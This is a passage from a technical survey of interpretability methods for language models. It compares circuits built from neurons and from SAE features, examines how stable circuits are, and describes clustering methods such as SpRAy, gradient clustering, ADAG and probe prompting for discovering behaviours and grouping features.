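Marks and colleagues tested their procedure on four grammatical constructions, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

| Construction | Example prompt | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
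| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

They varied the node threshold to get circuits of many sizes, then measured faithfulness on new prompts. Averaged over the four constructions, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the metric, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half. Completeness also differed greatly. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's preference for the right verb form, while getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds.

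The comparison favours the features in two ways. First, some of the nodes are error terms, each of which counts as one node but preserves a whole vector. Marks and colleagues themselves say that error terms can't fairly be compared with neurons for this reason. Second, their "neurons" were entries of the residual stream and of the blocks' outputs, which are poor units. Both results also describe only part of the model, because Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness from layer 2 upwards. They left out the earliest layers because features there respond to particular words, and the new prompts contain different ones.

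To see how the model gets the verb right across a relative clause, they raised the node threshold until only 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand. The circuit has two pathways:

- Features in the early layers detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and then generally promote verbs of the matching form.
- Starting from the same detectors, other features recognise the boundaries of the relative clause, and attention carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model has to choose the verb.

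This is a plausible account of how a model might avoid agreeing with "managers" instead of "athlete". But the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, so about four fifths of the metric is lost when everything outside the circuit is set to its average. This is hard to reconcile with the result that fewer than 100 nodes recover most of the metric, although this construction may need more nodes than the four constructions need on average. The two pathways are probably part of the computation, but the circuit leaves much of it out.

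The circuit for prepositional phrases looks very similar. The two circuits share over 85% of their features, including many that detect both kinds of phrase. Marks and colleagues found less overlap with the circuits for simple agreement and for agreement within a relative clause. In both of those cases, nothing separates the subject from its verb.

### Verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues repeated the tests in a model about a hundred times larger and added neurons taken before the MLP's output projection. For each construction, they scored the units on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-scoring ones, and evaluated the circuit on 40 other pairs. The SAE features came from Llama Scope.

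With integrated gradients, circuits of unprojected neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP closed this gap. The RelP circuits contain only about 200 neurons, while Llama has about 459,000 unprojected neurons at every token position.

The projection seems to make such a difference because the nonlinear function before it makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. No comparable step does this for the coordinates of the projected output. The attribution scores fit this explanation. Scores for unprojected neurons vary more and include more extreme values, so a few neurons can account for more of the total effect. The highest-scoring neurons are also spread fairly evenly across the layers, whereas the highest-scoring MLP outputs are concentrated in the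 last two.

The result held when Arora and colleagues used single prompts instead of pairs, and when they set ablated neurons to zero instead of their average. It also held in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 2B model, SAEs with about 65,000 features gave circuits no smaller than SAEs with 16,000.

### Neurons or SAE features?

These experiments remove one argument for SAEs, that only learned features give small circuits. For the MLP part of verb agreement, ordinary neurons do about as well. The two studies' figures are under 100 features and about 200 neurons, but they come from different models and different sets of units, so they don't show that features are twice as efficient.

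It is less clear whether neurons are as easy to understand as features. Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 neurons for agreement across a prepositional phrase. One neuron in layer 17 activates on plural nouns in several languages, which is what the task requires. The highest-scoring neuron at the last position is harder to interpret, with positive activations on the English word "it" and negative ones on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Marks and colleagues' human raters found features easier to interpret than neurons, but most of the neurons they saw were not unprojected. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too big for a person to interpret easily.

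SAEs also cover parts of the model that MLP neurons don't. The only candidates for the 200-neuron circuits were MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept running as usual. Such a circuit can show which neurons register a plural subject and which promote a plural verb, but not how attention carries the information from the first group to the second. Features on attention outputs can show how this happens.

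The evidence is also narrow, since the direct comparison covers one grammatical task. Ameisen and colleagues' broader tests favoured transcoders, but Arora and colleagues object that these tests didn't trace through all the neurons with gradients. Arora and colleagues suggest trying neurons before learned features. That seems sensible for open models, because neurons require no extra training and give a baseline that any dictionary ought to beat.

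### Five GPT-2 predictions

David Udell, writing on the forum LessWrong, applied Marks and colleagues' procedure to single predictions by GPT-2 small. Udell argued that if a circuit explains a prediction, the features closest to the output should make sense of it, and each step backwards should add to the explanation. The first test was whether the top feature promoted the token the model predicted.

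| Prompt | Model's top token | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Code |

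Udell counted only the parenthesis and "question" features as matches. Even for those two prompts, the features further back explained nothing. For each prompt, two of the three strongest upstream features had no clear meaning, and the third seemed to promote casual exclamations. The prompts shared two of these three features, although one was a copyright notice and the other a line from *Hamlet*. The shared features may be like the 12 neurons that Arora and colleagues removed, which appeared in every circuit.

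Five prompts is a small sample, and the test is strict. A feature for surnames of people named Michael helps explain "Jordan", even if it doesn't explain why the model chose Jordan over other Michaels. But researchers usually publish the circuits that make sense, so a report of ones that don't is useful. It also shows that a method can pick out features with large effects without making the prediction any easier to understand.

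Udell concluded that explanatory circuits probably need features that span several layers, as in Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoders. The experiment doesn't establish this, because Udell didn't test such features on the same prompts. The Llama capitals circuit is a partial counterexample. Each of its neurons belongs to a single layer, and researchers could still find the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin, though they selected the most meaningful neurons by hand.

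### Stability under new data

A circuit also depends on which prompts the analyst used. Gradient estimates partly explain the low overlap that Méloux and colleagues found when they resampled their data. With attribution patching, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often larger than the mean score, whereas with exact effects it was about half the mean.

Better estimates can make circuits more consistent across sets of prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and searched for a circuit with each set, using both conductance and its common shortcut. Across four models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with the shortcut, and were about as faithful.

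They also prove that the shortcut can rank units in the wrong order even when the metric is a sum of separate contributions, while conductance can't. Suppose the input moves from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$, one unit's activation is $x^2$, and the metric includes the square of that activation. The unit contributes 1 in total. The shortcut averages the metric's slope with respect to the activation, $2x^2$, evenly over $x$ and gives the unit 0.67. A second unit that contributes 0.8 at a constant slope would therefore rank above it. Conductance weights each slope by how much the activation changes at that point, and gives the correct value of 1.

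Scores for single prompts can vary even more than the circuits do. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 connections missed perfect faithfulness by 0.27, and larger circuits missed it by up to about 80. Wu and colleagues attribute most of these extreme scores to the formula. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, so when the full model's effect is close to zero, a small difference between the two produces a large ratio. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.2, faithfulness is 20. An analyst who sees such a score should check the difference between the two effects before concluding that the circuit is poor.

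### Stability under new settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the settings. For Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, they tried seven combinations of attribution method, averaging rule and replacement value, and compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. In one of the tasks, "greater-than", the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt.

| Task | Connections in the circuit | Prompts where the circuit and model disagree | Lowest overlap with the median circuit |
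|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 10–33 | 19–41% | 9% |
| Name picking | 3–12 | 69–82% | 7% |
| Verb agreement | 16–25 | 73–76% | 53% |

At the lowest overlap for name picking, two circuits shared one connection out of 14. With circuits this small, swapping a few connections changes the overlap a lot. The circuits for name picking and verb agreement also fail to match the model on most prompts, so their instability is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be. The greater-than result is stronger evidence of instability, because most of those circuits matched the model on about 80% of prompts, yet one shared only three connections out of 35 with the median circuit. Two circuits can therefore reproduce the same behaviour about equally well with almost entirely different connections.

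### Stability under new wording

The findings seem to conflict on how much rephrasing a prompt changes the circuit. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from paraphrased datasets overlapped by 80% on average. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the verb-agreement task in several templates and found a circuit for each prompt individually. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

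Both results can be true. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and an average over the same mixture of phrasings can be stable even if the model processes each phrasing differently. The Pythia-70M results are also consistent with this, since the circuits for agreement across relative clauses and across prepositional phrases were nearly the same, while those for the other constructions differed more.

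An averaged circuit may thus combine several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows this with an equal mixture of two tasks. In GPT-2, 98% of the connections in the mixed circuit also appeared in the circuit for at least one of the two tasks. The search did not indicate that the data contained two tasks.

Wu and colleagues used sparse models trained for coding to test whether training a model to use fewer weights forces it to reuse one circuit for every template. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the overlap may only mean that each part of the model was used for more tasks.

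An analyst who tries to change a model's behaviour using a circuit found with one wording may find that it fails with another. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, they used a circuit from one prompt to encourage a plural verb on a second prompt, and the model shifted towards the singular instead. Such failures may not be common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* also tested 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and each variant's circuit failed on the other in only seven pairs. All these stability studies use connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so we don't yet know whether circuits of SAE features or neurons are any more stable.

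## Grouping inputs to discover behaviours

Researchers found the circuits described so far by starting with a behaviour they had already named, such as verb agreement or recalling a capital. To discover behaviours without a hypothesis, they usually run the model on many texts, represent each text by a vector of values from inside the model, and group the texts with similar vectors. They treat each group, called an input cluster, as a candidate behaviour. Grouping by topic or wording would be less suitable, because a model may process similar texts differently and very different texts in the same way.

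### Clustering heatmaps from image classifiers

This approach was first developed for image classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on a public set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. Both recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 82% and 80%.

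The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that RelP later adapted, to see what the classifiers relied on. It produces a heatmap that scores each pixel's contribution to the answer. On one photograph, the network's highest scores were on the horse and rider, but the older classifier's were on a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

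People can't study thousands of heatmaps one by one, so the researchers developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group them by spectral clustering.
4. Inspect the clusters that stand out clearly from the rest.

Spectral clustering links every pair of heatmaps, with stronger links between more similar ones. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to give each heatmap new coordinates, which place strongly linked heatmaps close together. It then clusters the heatmaps by those coordinates. The eigenvalues of the matrix help show how many clusters there are, because a large gap between consecutive eigenvalues suggests well-separated groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues don't say why they chose this method. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut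 Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) suggests they may have chosen it partly because it can find clusters with irregular shapes.

SpRAy found four clusters in the older classifier's horse images: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding scenery, source tags in portrait images, and source tags in landscape images. The two tag clusters seem to reflect a single strategy. They are probably separate because the heatmaps record where the important pixels are, and the tag's position depends on the image's shape.

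The researchers confirmed that the tag mattered by editing images. Removing it from a horse photograph stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and adding it to a photograph of a sports car changed the answer from "car" to "horse". SpRAy also revealed a problem in the neural network that the researchers had missed when looking through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the images, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane photographs. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) then automated part of the inspection. It scored how well the clusters separated, trying several numbers of clusters, to flag the classes most likely to have such problems.

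### Clustering gradients from a language model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the idea to next-token predictions. They described each prediction by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its parameters. If a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, small changes to that module's parameters should affect both losses in similar ways. Parameters that the model doesn't use for a prediction should have gradients near zero.

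A single weight matrix at a single token position shows what this compares. Let $x$ be the vector that enters the matrix and $\delta$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that comes out. The gradient for the matrix is the outer product of $\delta$ and $x$, so for two predictions

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \cos(x_1, x_2)\,\cos(\delta_1, \delta_2)$$

The similarity is high if the matrix receives similar inputs and its outputs affect the loss in similar ways. If either the inputs or the effects on the loss are unrelated, the similarity is close to zero. Real gradients add up contributions from many positions, so the relationship is less exact.

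Michaud and colleagues clustered 10,000 tokens that Pythia-70M predicted with a loss below 0.1 (a probability above 90%). They used this cutoff because a model that can't predict a token may have no mechanism for it, and because a very confident prediction seemed more likely to depend on a single skill. They also left out tokens that completed a three-token sequence found earlier in the text.

When the number of clusters was set to 400, many but not all of them were coherent. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a shared reason. Some were more abstract, such as one in which the model continued numerical sequences and the answers were many different numbers. In a small model trained on children's stories, one cluster contained only predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", while another seemed to involve choosing the right noun from earlier in the story.

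Putting each prediction in one cluster assumes that each depends on one skill, which Michaud and colleagues think is probably unrealistic. When they compared Pythia models of increasing size, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to each prediction.

They also tried the method on a small network trained on 500 artificial subtasks, where they knew which subtask each input belonged to. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different ones. But the cluster sizes didn't match how common the subtasks were. The true frequencies fell with rank according to a power law with an exponent of 1.4, while the exponent for the cluster sizes was about 1.1. So cluster sizes may be a poor guide to how often a model uses each skill, even when the clusters reflect real distinctions.

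### From clusters to circuits

Marks and colleagues combined this kind of clustering with their method for tracing circuits of SAE features. The result is a nearly automatic pipeline from raw text to thousands of circuits in Pythia-70M:

1. Take contexts from the Pile, a large public text corpus, and keep those where the model gives the correct next token with a loss below 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the experiment. These limits correspond to probabilities of about 90% and 74%.
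2. Drop simple repetitions, where the last token of the context and the answer have already appeared side by side earlier in the text.
3. Describe each context by a vector.
4. Cluster the vectors.
5. Trace a circuit for each cluster, setting ablated units to zero and using $-\log P$ of the next token as the metric.

They tried five kinds of vector for the third step:

| Vector | Two contexts are similar if |
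|---|---|
| Activations | the model is in a similar internal state |
| SAE feature activations | similar features are active |
| Indirect effects of model components | similar components affect the answer |
| Indirect effects of SAE features | similar features affect the answer |
| Parameter gradients | changing the same weights would affect both losses similarly |

The choice matters because many active features don't affect the model's prediction of the next token. Suppose two texts about football both activate a football feature at 4. The first also activates feature A at 1, and the second activates feature B at 1. The cosine similarity of the two texts' activations is 16/17, or 0.94. If only A and B affect the predictions, the similarity of the texts' indirect effects is 0. Clustering by activations would probably put the two texts together because of their topic, while clustering by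 effects would probably separate them.

Contexts also differ in length, so for activations and effects, Marks and colleagues either joined the vectors from the last few positions or added up the values over positions. Joining them preserves word order, but treats the same feature one token earlier as a different entry. Adding them up avoids this problem but loses word order.

Spectral clustering needs link strengths that aren't negative, so they converted each cosine similarity $C_{ij}$ to an angular similarity:

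$$\hat C_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(C_{ij})}{\pi}$$

Vectors that point in the same direction get 1, perpendicular vectors get 0.5, and opposite vectors get 0.

With 8,192 contexts, the similarity matrix has about 67 million entries. With the 100,000 contexts planned for parameter gradients, it would have 10 billion, so the gradients were clustered with k-means, a simpler algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ cluster centres. Each gradient also has an entry for each of about 19 million parameters. A random projection shortened it to 30,000 numbers by adding each entry, with a random sign, to about 32 randomly chosen totals. Such projections roughly preserve the distances between vectors.

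Marks and colleagues put the clusters online for anyone to browse. In cluster 382, the model continues numbered lists, for example by predicting "4" after "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter". The circuit for this seemingly single skill contains two kinds of mechanism. General succession features increment many different numbers and letters. Narrow features recognise when a phrase that earlier came before a particular number, such as 3, appears again, and copy that number forward. Together, the two kinds of feature produce the next number. The filter for repetitions doesn't remove such cases because "Chapter 4" hasn't appeared before, even though the model does some copying to predict it.

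In cluster 475, the model predicts "to" before a verb. One mechanism handles words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to". Another detects an object before "to", as in "They asked us to". The two mechanisms remain partly separate until both influence the output in the last layer.

These two mixtures need different remedies. A finer clustering might separate "excited to" from "asked us to", because they are different contexts. But it couldn't separate succession from copying if the model uses both to make the same prediction. In that case, the assumption of one skill per prediction has failed, and only the circuit can show the two skills separately.

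### Testing whether a cluster is one behaviour

Marks and colleagues say that evaluating their clusters is an important open problem. One simple check is whether a person can say what a cluster's members have in common. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M using susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data. In a random sample of these clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their members. This is good evidence that the clusters aren't arbitrary, but one clear theme can cover more than one mechanism, as "predicting 'to' before a verb" does.

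A faithful circuit isn't enough either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* mixed arithmetic prompts with "entity binding" prompts, which ask what is in a particular box, and traced circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
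| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

On each task, the mixed circuit is at least as faithful as that task's own circuit, so a high faithfulness score can't rule out a mixture.

A more demanding test is to split a cluster, trace a circuit for each part, and see whether each circuit works on the other part. Random splits provide a baseline, because even two samples of the same behaviour give somewhat different circuits.

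In the same study, the researchers ran this test on groups found by clustering. For each prompt, they took the smallest set of connections that accounted for 99% of the attribution, recorded only whether each connection was in the set, and compressed the result to 20 numbers. They then grouped the prompts with k-means. For GPT-2, a mixture of name-picking and repeated-sequence prompts split into seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task. The circuits for repeated sequences were highly faithful on those sequences but scored near zero on almost all name-picking prompts, and the name-picking circuits showed the reverse. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks.

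Differences within a task were harder to detect. In seven of the 136 pairs of variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other. Clustering largely separated the variants in all seven, and the resulting circuits showed a clear division in four pairs and a weaker one in a fifth. Random splits showed a division in two of the seven. In the other 129 pairs, circuits transferred in both directions (43 pairs) or in only one (86 pairs), and clusters weren't consistently better than random splits. The method therefore seems useful for finding sharp differences between mechanisms, but a cluster may still contain partly different mechanisms when the method finds no difference.

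Different circuits don't always mean different behaviours, however. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the features behind a probe's reading of concepts such as toxicity, using 100 prompts per concept. The graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's reading appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Two prompts may share the important part of a mechanism even if most connections in their graphs differ.

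### How the settings change the answer

Researchers usually have to choose the number of clusters themselves. Michaud and colleagues used 400 for their examples, but they had no way of knowing the right number, so they tried many values when studying cluster sizes. The 400 is therefore not an estimate of how many skills Pythia-70M has. For spectral clustering, Marks and colleagues chose the number that gave the most clusters with more than one context. This rule favours small clusters, since 8,192 contexts would get the best possible score if they formed 4,096 pairs.

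*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* used the gap statistic to choose the number of clusters. This statistic compares how tight the clusters are with how tight they would be in data without structure. It gave seven clusters for the GPT-2 mixture, which contained three variants of each task. It gave too many for the smaller single-task mixtures, so the researchers used the known number of variants instead, which would not be available in a search for unknown behaviours.

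Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, make the level of detail adjustable. They cluster many sampled answers to one prompt instead of many prompts. Each answer has two vectors, one for its meaning and one for how much each transcoder feature in the prompt contributed to it. The algorithm minimises

$$H + \beta\,\big[\gamma D_{\text{meaning}} + (1-\gamma) D_{\text{attribution}}\big]$$

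where $H$ is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which penalises having many clusters, and each $D$ measures how far the answers are from their cluster's centre. Raising $\beta$ allows more clusters, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between meaning and attribution.

Qwen3-8B named many different artists in 500 sampled answers to the question of who sang "If god was one of us". Clustering the answers with $\beta$ at 0.5 gave three clusters, which differed in style: solo artists with the song title in bold, bands with a longer description, and plain answers without bold. At 0.75 there were five clusters. The band cluster, for example, had split into answers that listed a group's members and answers that described its genre. At 1.0 there were nine. The smaller clusters shared many of their top features with the larger ones they came from, so the levels are at least partly consistent. An analyst interested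 in factual errors and one interested in writing style might reasonably choose different levels.

Meaning and attribution also gave different groupings, and clusters that were tight in one were often loose in the other. To see which clusters reflected something the model uses, Cho and colleagues took the top features from one typical answer in each cluster, scaled them, and measured whether the logits for other answers in the cluster changed in the expected direction. The rank correlation between the strength of the scaling and the change in logits was 0.20 to 0.35 for their joint clusters, depending on the settings, and −0.13 to 0.05 for clusters based on meaning alone. This suggests that attribution adds useful information, although the correlations are weak. The test didn't include clusters based on attribution alone, so it doesn't show that meaning adds anything.

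The level of detail in the attribution vector also affects the clusters. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a circuit for each prompt and groups the circuits into families. It compares three descriptions of a circuit: which attention heads and MLP blocks it contains, which connections it contains, and which directions within each connection carry the signal. The more detailed descriptions gave better clusters, since a list of heads can't distinguish two prompts if the model uses the same head for a different purpose in each.

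### Searching through annotated graphs

Another way to look for unknown behaviours is to make an attribution graph for each of many prompts and search for unusual graphs. This used to be impractical because a researcher needs one to two hours to annotate each graph. Patel and colleagues used a language model to annotate them instead, at about five cents for a heavily pruned graph, so 1,000 graphs would cost roughly $50.

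The researchers collected 1,000 snippets of one or two sentences from Wikipedia and made a graph of how Gemma 2 2B continued each one. A second language model, GPT-5.4, rated how interesting the annotated graphs were on several criteria. The researchers used the ratings to select ten graphs, read those themselves, and found two interesting.

- **"Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North"** led to "Fork". Many features related to rivers were active, although the text doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".
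- **"Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best"** led to "Animated". The graph had separate groups of features for animation, documentaries and other award categories, which suggests that the model was promoting several possible answers at once.

Patel and colleagues interpret the river features as a sign that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so the features may help to produce "Fork" without the model planning the words after it. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by suppressing the features and checking whether the model still writes "Fork" but stops mentioning a river.

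The researchers found just two interesting graphs out of 1,000, but they had to read only ten. We don't know how many of the other 990 were interesting. The ratings also depend on the second model's standard for what is interesting and on whether the annotations are right.

The two approaches also search different kinds of text. Michaud and colleagues and Marks and colleagues kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently, while Patel and colleagues tried to avoid nearly certain predictions. The clustering pipelines might therefore have excluded the Academy Award prompt, which has several competing answers. They also exclude confident mistakes, which matters to anyone searching for unwanted behaviour.

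## Grouping features that play the same role

An attribution graph may still contain hundreds of features after pruning, and many of them mean nearly the same thing. Some are the result of feature splitting, and others belong to chains of similar features across layers, like the Copenhagen one. A graph with 585 features has about 171,000 possible connections between pairs. Merging the features into eight clusters reduces that number to 28. Merging also helps with experiments, because suppressing just one of ten Texas features may have no visible effect.

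A researcher who groups features by hand reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly, looks at the tokens it promotes, and puts features that seem to do the same job into one feature cluster. This takes one to two hours per graph, according to Patel and colleagues. The *CLT-Forge* software from Draye and colleagues lets users define clusters, connect them and run experiments on them, but users still have to decide which features belong together. On 15 graphs that came with the circuit-tracer library, human annotators grouped an average of only 34 features out of several hundred.

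Three automatic methods group features based on different evidence. One uses attributions, another uses activations on specially written prompts, and the third uses written descriptions of the features.

### Clustering attribution profiles

In *ADAG*, released in April 2026, Arora and colleagues compare features by what drives them and what they promote. For a feature with activation $f$ on some prompt, they compute an attribution profile with two parts:

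$$\text{in}_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}, \qquad \text{out}_j = f\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial f}$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector for input token $i$, and $z_j$ is the logit of candidate output $j$, one of the model's top five tokens. The gradients come from RelP's backward pass. The first part estimates how much of the feature's activation comes from each input token. The second part estimates how much the feature adds to each candidate's logit, including effects that pass through later tokens. The usual evidence for labelling a feature doesn't include those effects. Arora and colleagues leave out the special token that begins every text, because it receives most of the attribution in later layers.

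To compare two features on a prompt, they take the cosine similarity of the input parts and of the output parts. They set any negative value to zero and combine the results, $a$ and $b$, by their harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of the two numbers. If two features have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.3, the score is 0.54 / 1.2 = 0.45, while an ordinary mean would give 0.6. An output similarity of −0.8 is set to zero, which makes the score zero. Two neurons with that output similarity might both respond to "Dallas", with one promoting "Austin" and the other suppressing it. If an analyst put them in one cluster and doubled their activations, the two effects would largely cancel.

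ADAG then averages the scores over all the prompts on which both features survived pruning. Features that never appear together get a similarity of zero. An average over one prompt counts as much as an average over fifty, so some similarities depend on very little data. The rule also tends to put features for different states in different clusters. A Texas feature and a California feature each stand for the state in their own prompts, but they are seldom important on the same prompt.

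The last step is spectral clustering, as in SpRAy. With the similarities in a matrix $S$ and each feature's total similarity on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, ADAG computes

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$$

K-means takes its coordinates from the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues, where $k$ is the number of clusters. Arora and colleagues set $k$ by hand to 64 for the capitals questions, 20 for the harmful medical advice and 256 for two-digit addition.

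They wanted clusters that were similar in size, contained similar features, and didn't mix features with opposite effects, so they compared several methods on these three measures. Imbalance is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean, and 0 is ideal. Cohesion is the silhouette score, which compares how close a feature is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. The last column is the share of pairs within clusters whose effects on the candidate outputs all have opposite signs. These are the results for 64 clusters on the capitals questions:

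| Method | Imbalance | Cohesion | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Ordinary mean, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 1.5% |
| ADAG without normalising by $D$ | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero, without normalising | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| k-means on the profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
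| Ward clustering on the profiles | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |
| Standard spectral clustering on the profiles | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

With 64 clusters, imbalance can't exceed about 7.9, which it reaches when one cluster contains nearly all the features. Standard spectral clustering came close to this maximum. ADAG also uses spectral clustering, so its advantage must come from how it measures similarity and from the normalisation. The ordinary mean, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, would be a poor measure of similarity. It would give the pair with similarities of 0.9 and −0.8 a score of 0.525, more than half the maximum, even though the two features work against each other.

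An unnormalised version of ADAG had higher cohesion than the standard one, but its clusters were much less even and it had more opposing pairs. A silhouette score of 0.19 is low in absolute terms, which suggests that many features lie between clusters, so a slightly different method could easily put them in different clusters.

### What the profiles merge

On the capitals questions, ADAG made clusters for particular states, with labels such as "Rhode Island" and "Ohio geography". It also separated neurons that promote an answer from those that suppress it. One cluster, for example, suppresses southern capitals. The Dallas question involves 25 of the 64 clusters, including some with labels about Iowa and Hawaii. Most of the 25 have little effect on the answer.

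ADAG put Dallas and Texas in one cluster, which it labelled "Dallas Texas". None of the other 63 labels includes Texas. Researchers who had made groups by hand for the same model kept the two apart. ADAG's version contains the right neurons but doesn't show the step from the city to the state.

The reason is probably that a profile records how a feature relates to the input and the output, but not its place between them. If Dallas neurons activate Texas neurons, and these promote "Austin", both kinds of neuron trace back to the token "Dallas" and forward to the same answer, so their profiles are similar even though one kind comes before the other. ADAG computes connections between neurons but doesn't use them for clustering.

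In Qwen3 32B, a larger model, the method produced a similar cluster, "Austin Dallas capital". Arora and colleagues found Qwen's circuit cleaner than Llama's. It consisted mainly of a general cluster for capitals, clusters for particular states and a cluster that suppresses state names.

### Sorting features with probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, test each feature on new prompts. They worked with Gemma 2 2B and a public cross-layer transcoder, starting from graphs that typically contain 600 to 5,000 features. Their method has five steps:

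1. Keep the most influential features, up to 95% of the total influence.
2. Ask a language model to list the main concepts in the original prompt and write about five probe prompts with a similar structure. For the Dallas prompt, these include "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin".
3. Record how strongly each feature activates on every token of every probe, and summarise the results as the feature's signature.
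4. Use fixed rules to assign the feature one of four roles, and name it after a token.
5. Merge features with the same role and name into a cluster, leaving out those whose role or name is inconsistent across the probes.

The probes help because a single prompt can leave a feature's role ambiguous. One feature peaked on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, so it might have been just a detector for that word. On the probes, it also peaked on "the" and "as", and it activated most strongly on "the" just before "capital city". The feature seems to respond to what comes next, and the pipeline named it "Say (capital)".

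The signature includes how often the feature peaks on the same token, how many different tokens it peaks on, and whether those are function words (such as "is" or "of") or content words. Two other entries are simple formulas:

$$F = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{highest on function words} - \text{highest on content words}}{\text{highest overall}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{peak} - \text{mean}}{\text{peak}}$$

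If a feature's activation peaks at 60 on function words and at 12 on content words, $F$ is 80. If its peak on a probe is 50 and its mean is 30, $R$ is 0.4, which means the activation is spread over much of the text. The pipeline takes the median of $R$ over the probes that activate the feature.

The rules apply in order, and the first match decides the role:

| Role | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
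| Single-word detector | Peaks on one token in at least 80% of probes, and never on another | "iPhone" |
| Say X | $F$ is at least 50, the peaks are on function words with confidence of at least 0.9, and the feature is in layer 7 or later | Say (founder) |
| Relationship | Median $R$ is below 0.45 | (capital) related |
| Concept | At least half the peaks are on content words, or $F$ is below 50 | Edward Hopper |

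Features in the first few layers that match none of the first three rules count as single-word detectors by default. The pipeline excludes any features still unclassified. An analyst can trace every decision to a threshold and change that threshold, which is harder with spectral clustering or a language model's judgement.

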